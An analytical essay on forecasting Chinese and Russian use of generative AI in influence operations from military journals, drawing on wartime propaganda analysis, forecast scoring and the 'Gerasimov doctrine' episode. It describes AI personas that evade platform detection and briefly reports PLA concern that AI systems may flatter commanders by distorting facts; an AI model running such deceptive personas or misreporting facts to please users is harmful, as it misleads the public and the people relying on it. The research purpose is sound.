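# Forecasting the use of generative AI in influence warfare from foreign military journals

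## What military journals are and how analysts forecast from them

Military journals are periodicals in which officers, academy instructors and defence scientists discuss how their forces fight and might fight in future. China, Russia, the United States and many other countries publish them, and foreigners who know the language can read much of their content. During the Cold War the US government translated foreign newspapers, broadcasts and military writing on a large scale, and analysts in universities and think tanks still read such material to judge what a foreign force intends. Since 2023 some journal articles have discussed how generative AI, meaning models such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound on request, might be used to sway foreign publics, and analysts have used these articles to make forecasts.

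In October 2020 the Chinese military researcher Li Bicheng and three co-authors published a design for software that would take orders from a command centre, use AI to write posts to suit a chosen theme and tone, and release them through coordinated fake accounts. It is hard to tell from the paper what Chinese operations looked like in 2025, because the design might equally have been a blueprint that engineers had already begun to build or an academic's proposal that no commander ever read.

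### Influence operations and what generative AI changes in them

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target audience believes or does, and its organisers often hide their role. *Hostile Social Manipulation by Russia and China* (2019), a report from the US think tank RAND, lists targeted social media campaigns, forgeries, harassment of individuals, and the spreading of rumours and conspiracy theories among the tools. A common online form is astroturfing, the use of many fake accounts to make a view look popular. Some of these accounts are social bots, run wholly or partly by software. *The Rise of Generative AI* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2023) dates Russian bot networks to at least 2012 and Chinese ones to at least 2014. People were still involved in writing the posts, and repetition of the same posts often exposed the networks.

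Operators therefore had to either hire staff who could write like locals or save money and put out text that readers and platforms could spot. Marcellino and colleagues argue that a language model removes most of this trade-off, because it writes fluently, even in regional dialect, and replies sensibly to real users. Once the system is running, a large network costs little more than a small one. Each account can also word its posts differently, so platforms lose one of their best clues for spotting fake accounts. They see the main advance "in the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". An operator could run thousands of AI personas, which are fake identities whose posts, pictures and conversations come from a model. These personas could chat about sport and family for months and raise politics only occasionally. They estimate that about a hundred labelled examples might be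 enough to teach a model to write like a given kind of person.

Generative AI changes other parts of the work less, since operators must still acquire accounts and fluent text does not guarantee that anyone will care about it. But an organisation short of linguists gains more, and Chinese military researchers routinely complain of a shortage in theirs. They also lack colleagues who understand foreign societies, a problem that China's blocking of foreign websites makes worse. These shortages are one reason RAND's researchers expected the Chinese military to take an interest in generative AI.

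### The Chinese and Russian vocabulary

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party, and their first duty is to keep it in power. Much PLA writing on propaganda therefore starts from the fear that foreign information could undermine the Party at home. In the mid-2000s the PLA developed the Three Warfares (public opinion, psychological and legal warfare). Since the late 2010s its writers have increasingly turned to cognitive domain operations (认知域作战), which target how an adversary perceives, thinks and decides. China Brief's *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019) describes their targets as ranging from public opinion in peacetime to decision-making in war.

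The newer concept, cognitive domain operations, covers more than propaganda. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes its four parts: "reading the brain", "controlling the brain", "resembling the brain" (building better computers modeled on it) and "strengthening the brain". Influence operations fall mainly under "controlling the brain", so an analyst who treats every article on cognitive domain operations as an article about fake accounts will greatly overestimate interest in them.

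Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's term for the shift to warfare built around AI. It follows informatization, the earlier shift to warfare built around information and networks. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), calls intelligentization a top priority of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Official definitions lag behind the journals. Puranen and Kukkola (2025) point out in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* that China's current strategic guidelines still describe the prevailing form of war as "informatised".

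Russian officers write about "information confrontation", which covers struggle by technical and psychological means in the information sphere, including both hacking and propaganda. American organisations tend to treat those two as separate fields. NATO and many others use the looser term "cognitive warfare" for contests over how people think and decide. Translation can hide these differences. McReynolds warned in *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* (2015) that even the PLA's "network warfare" only roughly matches the American idea of cyber warfare.

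### Which publications carry weight

A text's value to a forecaster depends on who endorses it. The ranking below runs from guidance that a command has adopted down to one author's essay.

| Kind of text | Examples | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted doctrine | The PLA's 2020 trial guidelines on joint operations; US joint publications | The high command |
| Official reference work | The PLA's dictionary of military terms (2011) | A committee for the whole force, on the meaning of words |
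| Vetted textbook | *Science of Military Strategy*; *Science of Campaigns* | A leading military academy and many senior authors |
| Concept paper | NATO papers on cognitive warfare | A staff that is exploring an idea |
| Leading journal or newspaper | *China Military Science*; *PLA Daily*; Russia's *Voennaya Mysl* (*Military Thought*) | Official editors, and usually a named author |
| Specialist or professional journal | *National Defense Technology*; *Military Correspondent*; *Military Review*; *Joint Force Quarterly* | The author |

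Outsiders can see very little of the PLA's highest-ranking material. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, issued guidelines on joint operations in November 2020, and Morris (2026) reports in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that it has yet to release the text. The PLA may have had no doctrine on online influence to release. One part of a RAND study for the US Air Force is headed "No PLA Doctrine for Social Media". Forecasts about AI personas therefore rest almost entirely on sources in the lower rows of the table.

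The closest substitute for doctrine is the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for senior officers. The PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and its National Defense University have produced six editions in four decades. McReynolds explained that analysts trust the academy's version because dozens of high-level authors work on it for years and vet it heavily, whereas officers who theorise about information warfare on their own "are often speaking only for themselves". Specialists still disagree about what an edition proves. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, treats the university's 2020 edition as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes AI and cognitive operations essential to Chinese strategy. Morris finds that it mostly recycles earlier thinking, and ranks the academy's 2013 edition above it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's reading favours caution about cognitive operations,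 since the 2020 edition's list of new domains of war includes space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence, but not the cognitive domain.

The PLA's dictionary also lacks the newer cognitive terms, but the current edition dates from 2011, before they became popular, so their absence is not evidence of official doubt.

*PLA Daily*, the PLA's flagship newspaper, is the easiest source to follow but one of the easiest to misuse. Its articles do not take a single position, so analysts can find support for a thesis they already hold. The paper runs long series of essays by named researchers. One column, "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare", had passed 70 instalments by April 2023, according to the notes to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Liu, who covers the Chinese military for the *South China Morning Post*, reported one commentary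 that urged the PLA to speed up its use of AI after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, and another article on the danger that AI systems will flatter commanders by distorting facts to suit them.

*National Defense Technology*, where Li's design appeared, publishes technical proposals, while *Military Correspondent* is a professional magazine for the PLA's journalists. An article in either is good evidence that its author had the idea and that editors considered it worth publishing. For his 2023 RAND report on psychological warfare, Beauchamp-Mustafaga combined such articles with military books, media reports and patent filings, and conceded that none of them was "singularly authoritative".

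Western journals often include a notice that their articles are not official positions. The editors of the Modern War Institute's *The Modern War Journal* (2026), at the US Military Academy, state that all content is the authors' personal opinion. Readers used to such notices may take an essay in *PLA Daily* for the same kind of free opinion. This is an example of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign organisation thinks, plans and publishes as one's own does. Others overcorrect and assume that a party army prints only what it has already decided. Chinese and Russian military writing also need to be read differently. Puranen and Kukkola explain that the PLA and Party leadership settle the official description of the "form of warfare", whereas Russian authors use more varied and contested terms. They add that Russia's military debates do not entirely match how its Ministry of Defence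 prepares for war.

Misjudging how authoritative a text is can mislead analysts for decades. *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two PLA colonels, argued for fighting a stronger enemy by financial, legal, media and other non-military means. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute has published a paper titled *Unrestricted Warfare is Not China's Master Plan*. Yet in a 2025 paper, according to a summary in Air University's *Chinese Propaganda*, US Air Force officer Graham Auten argued that China had put the book's tactics into practice. China's use of similar tactics is weak evidence for his view, because a government can arrive at them without following the book.

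### From an article to an operation

To get from the 2020 design to a prediction about 2025, an analyst has to assume that the author knows what the institution wants, that the article reflects that interest, that the interest becomes a programme with money and staff, that the programme becomes an operation, and that outsiders detect the operation. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it. The chance that the operation takes place is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, and the chance that outsiders also detect it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. This calculation leaves out operations that would have happened without any article, so a forecast from journals also needs a baseline, which is the prediction a careful person would make without reading them.

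Some authors know less than their rank suggests. RAND's *Deciphering PLA Media Commentaries on North Korea* (2015) warned that the PLA's media commentators had little impact on China's policy towards North Korea, and that American and South Korean analysts should not overemphasise what they wrote. Technical authors can be better informed. In April 2023 a team led by a researcher at the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, which supplies command systems to the PLA, wrote that Chinese firms were two to three years behind ChatGPT and that the military industry lagged far behind those firms. Beauchamp-Mustafaga gave this judgement weight because the lead author was likely to know the PLA's equipment well.

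An informed author may still be arguing with the institution instead of reporting its wishes. In a 2022 article in *Military Correspondent*, two PLA researchers wrote that "we must have the courage to use social bots" against Western criticism. People do not usually call for the courage to do what their organisation already does, so the sentence is better evidence of a debate than of a capability. Much of the writing on generative AI is also about the threat from the United States, which PLA authors widely believe is using or building such tools against China. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reasonably argues that this defensive framing does not rule out offensive use, but his argument allows an analyst to read almost any article on the subject as a sign of offensive interest. The number of articles can also mislead. Two of the teams whose work he cites republished their 2023 articles in a second journal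 within about three months, so an analyst who did not check for duplicates would count each article twice.

Purchasing records are the best open evidence that an interest has become a programme. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report from CSET at Georgetown University, examined requests for proposals that the PLA had published and found some for technology to generate and detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. A request shows that a PLA office wanted the tool, which is more than an essay can show, but not that anyone delivered it. Enthusiasm for generative AI can also lead to programmes outside influence warfare. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the US security company Recorded Future, found that the PLA and China's defence industry have likely bought the technology for intelligence work, such as analysing open sources.

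Political concerns can also stop a programme. Some Chinese experts found that ChatGPT answered "China" when asked where COVID-19 came from, and officials have reason to fear a model that produces such answers under their authority. Marcellino and colleagues left open whether the Party would tolerate unorthodox text even for foreign readers, since Chinese covert campaigns have mostly repeated domestic propaganda.

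The PLA might finish a tool but hold it back for a war over Taiwan. The organisation that acts may also not be the one whose journals the analyst has read. Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists the Party's Propaganda Department, the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Public Security and others as likely participants in online influence. If one of them runs AI personas, a forecast from PLA journals will look correct even though the reasoning behind it was wrong.

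Detection comes last, and generative AI makes it harder. Even when investigators find a network, they often establish only that it is "linked to China", not which organisation ran it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga assumed that the PLA was a relatively high performer partly because outsiders had attributed so little to it, but they would also have attributed little to it if it had done very little.

### Inputs and outputs

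Researchers can study influence warfare through its outputs, which are the campaigns that platforms, governments and researchers have detected, or through its inputs, which are the concepts, research papers, patents and purchases that come before them. Beauchamp-Mustafaga works mainly on inputs. In his testimony he described the study of observed behaviour as "inherently an incomplete and retrospective reverse engineering of Chinese intent and capabilities". Investigators see only the campaigns that are detected, and only after the event. In China Brief's *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* (2021), he and Jessica Drun had already criticised studies of Taiwan's 2018 elections for dwelling on the impact of disinformation and neglecting how the Party had planned and prepared for it.

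Beauchamp-Mustafaga's best example of what inputs can offer is a 2021 article by researchers from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and its Strategic Support Force, then its space and cyber arm. They trained language models on the Twitter activity of 21 prominent American politicians, then used them to sort 20 sitting senators and governors into four political factions. Intelligence analysts checked the results. Nobody could have learned of this work by collecting fake accounts. Beauchamp-Mustafaga concluded that it appeared to be meant to identify politicians whom China might support or oppose in elections. The stated purpose was to help intelligence analysts assess American political leanings and the future of relations with China, which every major foreign ministry wants to know. The article shows that the researchers could sort politicians, but the use of that ability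 in elections is an inference.

The case for forecasting from inputs, such as journal articles, is strongest when influence operations are hard to attribute, as the PLA's are. But only outputs, such as observed operations, can show whether a forecast was right. In February 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI in influence operations, and he acknowledged that it might have decided against doing so. He still told the commission that the question was how quickly and successfully the PLA would adopt the technology, not whether it would. He also took the scarcity of articles by Strategic Support Force researchers as a sign that little was under way, but a secret programme would also produce few articles.

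Analysts are also losing access to Chinese sources. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), published in the CIA's journal, describes Beijing's tighter controls on open sources. Morris reports that *China Military Science* appears to have closed to the public, that the PLA has withdrawn its air force and navy newspapers from foreign readers, and that new rules in February 2025 restricted what Chinese websites may publish on military matters. In wargames, Morris has watched colleagues playing China propose pre-emptive nuclear strikes early in a conflict, contrary to both the historical record and the textbooks, and expects more such mirror-imaging as fewer texts become available. Even good texts, in Morris's view, are "guideposts, not predictors" of behaviour. Machine translation has made the remaining articles easier to read, but analysts must still judge how much authority an author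 or a publication has, which Morris considers the harder part.

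## How to score a forecast drawn from texts, and a wartime record that was checked

Analysts who forecast from foreign texts seldom learn whether they were right, because the other government keeps its files closed. One exception was a group of Americans who used German broadcasts and newspapers during the Second World War to infer what German leaders were planning. The Allies later captured many of the German records, and Alexander George, who had been one of the analysts, checked the group's inferences against them. He published the results in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959).

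### Who the analysts were and how they reasoned

The analysts belonged to the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service (FBIS), a unit of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio. According to *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army thesis on early propaganda analysis, the unit grew out of a listening centre at Princeton that Harold Graves directed from autumn 1939. Graves had a journalism degree. Hans Speier, who headed the German section, was a German émigré who had studied Nazi war propaganda at the New School in New York, according to the CIA's *FBIS Against the Axis*.

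Graves later admitted that he had no idea how to begin. Someone advised him that scientific work meant classifying and counting, so the analysts did both, and soon found that they could spot patterns and draw inferences without counting. This recollection comes from the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), a declassified memorandum by an FBIS analyst who had spent two years studying the unit's history. Speier also made his staff sort each German commentary by the authority behind it, much as analysts now rank PLA publications.

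George described the analysts' reasoning as a chain read backwards. A country's situation shapes its leaders' estimates and expectations, and these shape policy. Policy sets the goals of propaganda, and the goals determine the techniques and finally the words on the radio. The analyst starts with the words, asks what goal would explain them, and then what estimate or intention would explain the goal. In a summary article, *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956), George added that analysts must consider alternatives by changing one link, for instance by supposing that Germany plans no offensive, and asking whether the broadcasts would then look different.

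British analysts did similar work on the V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets that Germany was developing in 1943. They assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German public on so important a matter, and concluded that the new weapon was real. Some senior Allied officers, tired of waiting for it, later suspected that the launch sites in France were a hoax. The analysts also reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not promise retaliation more than three months before Germany could deliver it, so they used the timing of his promises to estimate when Germany expected to be ready. George found partial support for an inference about the weapon's progress in Goebbels's diary, where Goebbels recorded in September 1943 Hitler's statement that British air raids had set preparations back by four to eight weeks.

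### What George found

In each of the 20 case studies in his book, George reconstructs the analysts' reasoning and compares their inferences with the historical record. According to the 1988 CIA memorandum, he found that 81 per cent of their inferences were accurate overall. The agency's review of the book, CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, shows that the percentage covers only the inferences that George could score. The figure's precision depends on how many he scored, which the memorandum does not give. If George had scored a random sample of 50, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, and with 500 it would be about 3.

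His best-documented success concerns the eastern front in 1943. Germany had launched huge offensives against the Soviet Union in the two previous summers. In late May, one of Eisenhower's senior officers returned from Washington with an appraisal that a third was coming, on a "monstrous" scale. The FCC analysts inferred from the propaganda that Germany planned nothing comparable. In his order of 13 March, Hitler had spoken only of seizing the initiative in certain sectors, and in May Goebbels wrote of a "limited offensive" towards Kursk, which began on 5 July.

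George counted the inference as correct. But Kursk became one of the largest battles of the war, and a stricter judge might have called it a major offensive and marked the inference wrong. George also had some reason to be generous, because he was a former member of the unit.

Other cases rest on thinner evidence. In 1942 German broadcasts to Brazil changed in tone and content. In May of that year Hitler authorised a strong submarine attack in Brazilian waters, and on 15 August U-boats torpedoed five Brazilian ships. George conceded that nobody had directly verified a link between the broadcasts and the plan, so the attacks are consistent with the inference drawn from the broadcasts but do not prove the reasoning behind it.

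The American analysts did worse than the British on the V-weapons and on North Africa, where the Allies landed in November 1942. According to the CIA reviewer, nobody had briefed the Americans to look for German anxiety about North Africa, so they kept looking for signs of concern about a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. An analyst who reads PLA journals only for evidence of AI personas could make the same mistake.

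It is also hard to tell how much the broadcasts contributed to the 81 per cent, because this depends on how often someone who had read only the newspapers would have been right. If that figure were 75 per cent, propaganda analysis would have added little. On Kursk it clearly added something, since both the pattern of earlier summers and the Washington appraisal pointed the other way. George concluded cautiously that propaganda analysis could become an objective diagnostic tool for certain kinds of inference and that its techniques could improve.

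### Counting words and reading single passages

Most content analysts of the 1930s and 1940s chose symbols or themes, counted how often each appeared, and looked for changes. *Content Analysis Introduction* quotes Harold Lasswell and two colleagues, who wrote in 1952 that there was no reason to use content analysis unless the question was quantitative. Lasswell ran a parallel project at the Library of Congress during the war. FBIS found his methods too simplified and too slow for weekly deadlines, and also dropped a complex coding system that the psychologist Jerome Bruner had helped devise.

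George argued that qualitative inferences, which rest on whether a theme appears at all, were usually stronger than inferences from how often it appears. A single phrase that a government has never used before may reveal more than many repetitions of an old one.

China's warnings to other countries illustrate the difference. In 1971 its Foreign Ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about an alleged American flight into Chinese airspace. Counting the warnings would have suggested steadily rising anger, but China had not retaliated after any of the previous 495, so the new one was no sign that it would. In December 1978 FBIS analysts checked their files and found that Chinese warnings to Vietnam contained threats that Beijing had not used since its 1962 war with India. China invaded Vietnam two months later. Both judgements depended on the files, because an analyst can call a phrase rare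 only after keeping track of the ordinary ones. George himself thought FCC analysts had gone too far in neglecting systematic procedures, and the CIA's reviewer suggested that the practical question was how best to combine the two approaches for each intelligence problem.

The number of journal articles on AI and propaganda mostly measures how fashionable the subject is. Details that authors rarely disclose, such as which unit tested a system or when it received one, are more useful.

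### Why propaganda is easier to read than a journal

A single authority directed German wartime propaganda. According to Terrazas's summary, Speier argued that a dictatorship has a monopoly on propaganda, whereas in a democracy each message competes with others. George made the related assumption that "propaganda is inescapably related to real policies", because leaders who want to steer the public cannot fill the radio with material unconnected to what they are about to do. Promising a weapon that never arrived would have harmed Goebbels.

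A researcher who predicts in a journal that AI personas will transform warfare faces no such penalty if nothing happens. Influence may also run in the opposite direction, because a broadcast carries out a policy that leaders have chosen, while many articles try to persuade leaders to choose one. Broadcasts came every day and concerned events weeks or months away, so analysts could quickly compare new output with old. Journal articles are fewer, and the programmes they propose may take years.

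Some actions leave more traces than others, even in the propaganda of a one-party state. A government has reason to prepare its people for a declaration of war that will shock them. It has less need to prepare them for welcome surprises, such as a victory or an increase in food rations. George also discussed at length the possibility that leaders would forgo preparation to avoid revealing their plans. Covert influence operations are close to the worst case for this method, because their organisers have no need to prepare the public and every reason to keep the operations secret.

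In Korea, by contrast, analysts had a mass campaign to work from. On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops had entered the war, FBIS analysts inferred from a very unusual Chinese propaganda campaign that China had committed at least 100,000 men. Other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". Terrazas describes the FBIS estimate as fairly accurate. He also reports that the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence distrusted the method, wanted analysts to confine themselves to the nature and direction of propaganda, and called further conclusions "dangerous" and "hazardous".

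### The likelihood ratio

George's habit of asking what the broadcasts would look like if Germany had other plans has a simple mathematical form. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. For a journal article, the analyst asks how likely such an article would be if the force is going to adopt the method, and how likely it would be if the force is not. The rule for updating is:

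odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a force will adopt AI personas within three years. The subject is fashionable, so officers will probably write about it whether or not the force adopts the method. The analyst puts the chance of seeing such an article at 95 per cent if the force will adopt the method and 80 per cent if it will not. Multiplying the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, raises the estimate from 30 to 34 per cent. The table compares this finding with two others. All the numbers are invented.

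| What the analyst finds | Chance if the force will adopt | Chance if it will not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An article on the fashionable subject | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 34% |
| No such article anywhere | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% |
| A contract award for a specific system | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |

The contract changes the estimate much more than the article does because a force seldom pays for a system it doesn't intend to use. The missing article also changes it more than the article does, since it is unusual not to write about a subject when everyone else is.

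That result depends on censors leaving the journals alone. If they suppress all such articles in 40 per cent of the cases where a programme exists, the ratio for the same silence is about 2.15 and the estimate rises to 48 per cent. Analysts have long found silence hard to interpret. During the war, an American monitoring mission listened for signs that Germany expected the Allied landings in Italy and heard none. The landings met light resistance, which is consistent with the Germans not knowing, but a command that knew might also have kept it off the air.

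A further error is to count the same fashion many times. If an analyst finds ten articles and applies the ratio of 1.19 to each, the estimate climbs to about 70 per cent. This would be right only if the articles were independent of each other, both when the force adopts the method and when it does not. Articles are far from independent when their authors follow the same slogans, cite each other and answer the same call for papers, so after the first few, each new article has a ratio close to 1.

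Analysts can estimate these ratios from past cases by listing the methods that a journal promoted ten or fifteen years ago, checking how many the force adopted, and doing the same for methods that the journal ignored. Studies that start from a known operation and search backwards for an article that foreshadowed it supply only half of this comparison, because they miss the articles that foreshadowed nothing. The CIA's early claims for propaganda analysis had a similar weakness, because its analysts decided in retrospect that earlier broadcasts would have allowed them to predict Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc.

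### What makes a forecast scorable

The analysts could have avoided the dispute over whether Kursk was a "major" offensive by defining the word in advance. To be scored, a forecast must specify an actor, an act, a date, and the evidence that would show whether it came true.

| Condition | Wording that nobody can score | Wording that someone can score |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "China" | A PLA unit, or a company working for one |
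| Act | "will exploit generative AI" | runs at least 100 AI personas aimed at readers outside China |
| Date | "in the coming years" | by 31 December 2027 |
| Evidence | "signs will emerge" | A government or platform publishes a report that names the unit or company |

A forecast also needs a probability, because "may" and "could" are compatible with every outcome. Much writing on foreign militaries relies on these words. Of the four conditions, forecasters who work from journals most often neglect the actor, because they switch easily between "the PLA" and "China." Only a forecast that names the PLA tests what can be learned from PLA journals. RAND's 2023 forecast from Li Bicheng's papers has to meet all four conditions.

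### The Brier score and the baseline

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened. For a yes-or-no event, the usual version is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

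This example uses invented probabilities for the forecast in the right-hand column of the table above. A baseline forecaster, who has read no journals, knows that Chinese bot networks are more than a decade old, that AI models are cheap, and that investigators seldom name a military unit. She says 20 per cent. A journal reader who knows all of this, and has also read the PLA's articles, says 40 per cent.

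| Outcome by 31 December 2027 | Journal reader (40%) | Baseline forecaster (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| A report names a PLA unit or contractor | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |
| No such report appears | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

One result is weak evidence of which of them is the better forecaster, since a person who gives 40 per cent expects to be on the wrong side of the outcome fairly often. Their average scores over many forecasts are a better comparison. If the journal reader's probabilities are correct, her average advantage equals the square of the gap between the two forecasts, here 0.2², or 0.04. It would take roughly 100 independent forecasts of this kind for that advantage to reach twice its standard error and so stand out from luck. For the fashionable article that moved an estimate from 30 to 34 per cent, the advantage would be only 0.0016, and detecting it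 would take more than 2,000 forecasts. No study of military journals has anything like that many cases, so a few hits or misses can expose a bad argument but cannot establish how accurate the method is.

The score also depends on the baseline. A weak baseline, such as the assumption that nothing will change, makes any reader of journals look perceptive when every large organisation is experimenting with AI. A fair baseline uses what a careful outsider would have known on the day of the forecast, including what the actor had done before, what the technology cost, and what comparable governments were doing. The forecaster should write down the baseline at the same time as the main forecast, because after the event people tend to remember having expected it.

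### Operations that nobody detects

George could look for German plans in German files, but someone scoring a forecast about the PLA usually has only the detected operations and has to treat any undetected ones as if they had not happened.

Undetected operations can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten operations a 70 per cent chance and a sceptic gives each 30 per cent. Seven take place, as the first forecaster predicted, but outsiders detect only three. A score based on detected operations would favour the sceptic.

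| Scored against | Forecaster who said 70% | Sceptic who said 30% |
|---|---|---|
| What happened (7 of 10) | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| What outsiders detected (3 of 10) | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The bias can also work against sceptics. Investigators who have read the journals may look hardest for the operations the journals describe, and may more readily attribute a network to the PLA if it matches an article, which would produce too many hits. Clumsy work, such as networks that repeat the same posts, is also easier to detect. A forecast that AI will make propaganda more convincing can therefore fail on the public record even if it is true, and a forecast that foreign propagandists will remain inept will tend to look accurate.

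It is better to forecast what the public will learn, as the example above does, and to give a separate probability that the operation takes place at all. Leaving undetected operations out of the score does not help, because every forecast that was settled would then come true, and whoever gave the highest probability would always score best. A forecaster might put the chance that a PLA unit runs AI personas at 60 per cent and the chance that a published report will name the unit, if it does, at one in three. Multiplying these gives a 20 per cent chance of such a report. Scorers can check that figure on the chosen date and wait for leaks, court cases or archives to test the other two.

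## The "Gerasimov doctrine": how one Russian article was misread

Since 2014 many Western officials and journalists have cited one Russian article as the plan behind Russia's war on Ukraine. It appeared on 27 February 2013 in *Voenno-promyshlennyi kur'er* (*Military-Industrial Courier*), a trade weekly published by Russian defence companies, under the name of General Valery Gerasimov, the newly appointed chief of the General Staff. Readers abroad called it the "Gerasimov doctrine" and read it as a plan for hybrid war, a term the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2025) uses for operations that combine military and non-military tools to reach a goal without large-scale force. Gerasimov had not announced a doctrine, and the scholar who coined the label later apologised for it.

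The FCC's analysts wrote down their inferences about Germany before they knew what Germany would do, but most Western readers of Gerasimov found his article only after the events it had supposedly predicted.

### What Gerasimov told the military scholars

*Gerasimov*, a study for Austria's National Defence Academy (Bilban, Grininger and Steppan, 2019), traces the article to a speech at the annual meeting of Russia's Academy of Military Sciences on 26 January 2013. The newspaper's editors noted this on the front page. They cut several graphics and the speaker's conclusions for the academy, and printed most of the rest.

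Gerasimov opened with the Arab Spring uprisings, which had begun in late 2010. In Robert Coalson's English translation, published by HuffPost, he warned that "a perfectly thriving state" could collapse into civil war and foreign intervention within months or even days. He wrote that non-military means had in many cases become more effective than weapons. He said governments now combined political, economic, informational and humanitarian measures with "the protest potential of the population" and concealed military action, and used open force only at a certain stage, often under the guise of peacekeeping.

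He illustrated these changes mostly with American or Western wars, citing Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and Libya in 2011. In Libya, outside powers imposed a no-fly zone and a naval blockade while private contractors worked with the armed opposition. Russian officials see the Arab Spring as a continuation of the "colour revolutions", the mass protests that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and elsewhere in the 2000s. Western commentators mostly welcomed those protests as steps towards democracy, but Moscow regards them as coups that Washington engineered.

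Much of the speech dealt with other matters, including combat robots, air and space defence, and the poor state of Russian military science. Gerasimov ended by quoting the Soviet strategist Aleksandr Svechin, who wrote that each war is "a unique case" and that no template fits it.

A diagram printed with the article did more than the prose to make it famous. It divides a conflict between states into six stages, from hidden origins to a post-war settlement. Non-military measures such as sanctions, diplomatic pressure and the formation of a political opposition outnumber military ones by four to one, and information confrontation runs through every stage. Gerasimov did not explain how he counted the measures, so the ratio shows emphasis and cannot be used as an estimate. The diagram also does not identify which state is applying the measures.

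### From a speech to a doctrine

At least one Western specialist, Roger McDermott, summarised the speech before the conflict in Ukraine began. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Gerasimov Links Russian Military Modernization to the Arab Spring*, published on 5 March 2013, he concluded that Gerasimov wanted modern networks for command, communications and surveillance, and he made no prediction about Ukraine.

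A year later, soldiers without insignia seized Crimea with almost no shooting, and Russia annexed it. Bilban and his co-authors traced how Western writers then interpreted the article. The first Western researcher they could find who linked it to Crimea for a wide English-speaking audience was Jānis Bērziņš, of Latvia's National Defence Academy, in April 2014. In May Michael John Williams published a paper called "Russia's New Doctrine". On 20 June the commentator Paul Goble called Putin's actions in Ukraine "an amazingly precise implementation" of Gerasimov's ideas. The next day Coalson, who worked for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, posted his translation on Facebook with a title calling it a "Russian Military Doctrine article".

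Mark Galeotti, then a professor at New York University, republished the translation on his blog on 6 July with his own comments, under the title "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear War". He called the label a placeholder, but described the article as the best and most authoritative statement yet of the ideas the label stood for. The phrase "non-linear" does not occur in Coalson's translation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Myth and Reality*, a sceptical analysis from October 2014, traced the term's popularity to a futuristic story that the Kremlin adviser Vladislav Surkov had published under a pseudonym that March, but it too attributed the term to Gerasimov.

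By late August the *Financial Times* was writing of a new phase "in the Gerasimov doctrine". Coalson's version reached HuffPost on 2 September under the headline "Top Russian General Lays Bare Putin's Plan for Ukraine". Coalson wrote in his introduction that the article revealed how Moscow saw American behaviour, but also that the goal was to create "a permanently operating front" across the enemy's territory. In the translation itself, that phrase appears in a list of methods that "have come into widespread use", and Gerasimov then describes how the world's leading states had adopted such changes.

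Gerasimov did not use the word "hybrid" either. Two US Marine Corps officers, James Mattis and Frank Hoffman, had developed the idea of hybrid war in the mid-2000s. NATO officials applied it to Russia in the summer of 2014, and by the end of the year leading English-language media had linked it to Gerasimov. The label later appeared in a US Army handbook and in an essay by US senator Chris Coons.

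Galeotti added a disclaimer to his post in early 2017 and published a full retraction in *Foreign Policy* in March 2018. Galeotti (2018) wrote that the doctrine did not exist and that his term had "acquired a destructive life of its own". The post appeared more than three months after the annexation of Crimea, so he applied the label in hindsight, although his account suggests that he coined it first and that Crimea then made it popular. He also took more blame than he deserved, since Williams and Coalson had already used the word "doctrine" in their titles.

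### Bartles's rereading

Charles Bartles, an analyst at the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, disputed the popular reading in *Getting Gerasimov Right*, which *Military Review* published in early 2016 with an English translation of the article. He argued that Gerasimov was explaining how he saw the world and the future of war, not proposing a new Russian way of fighting. The timing supports Bartles, since Gerasimov gave the speech ten months before the protests in Kyiv began.

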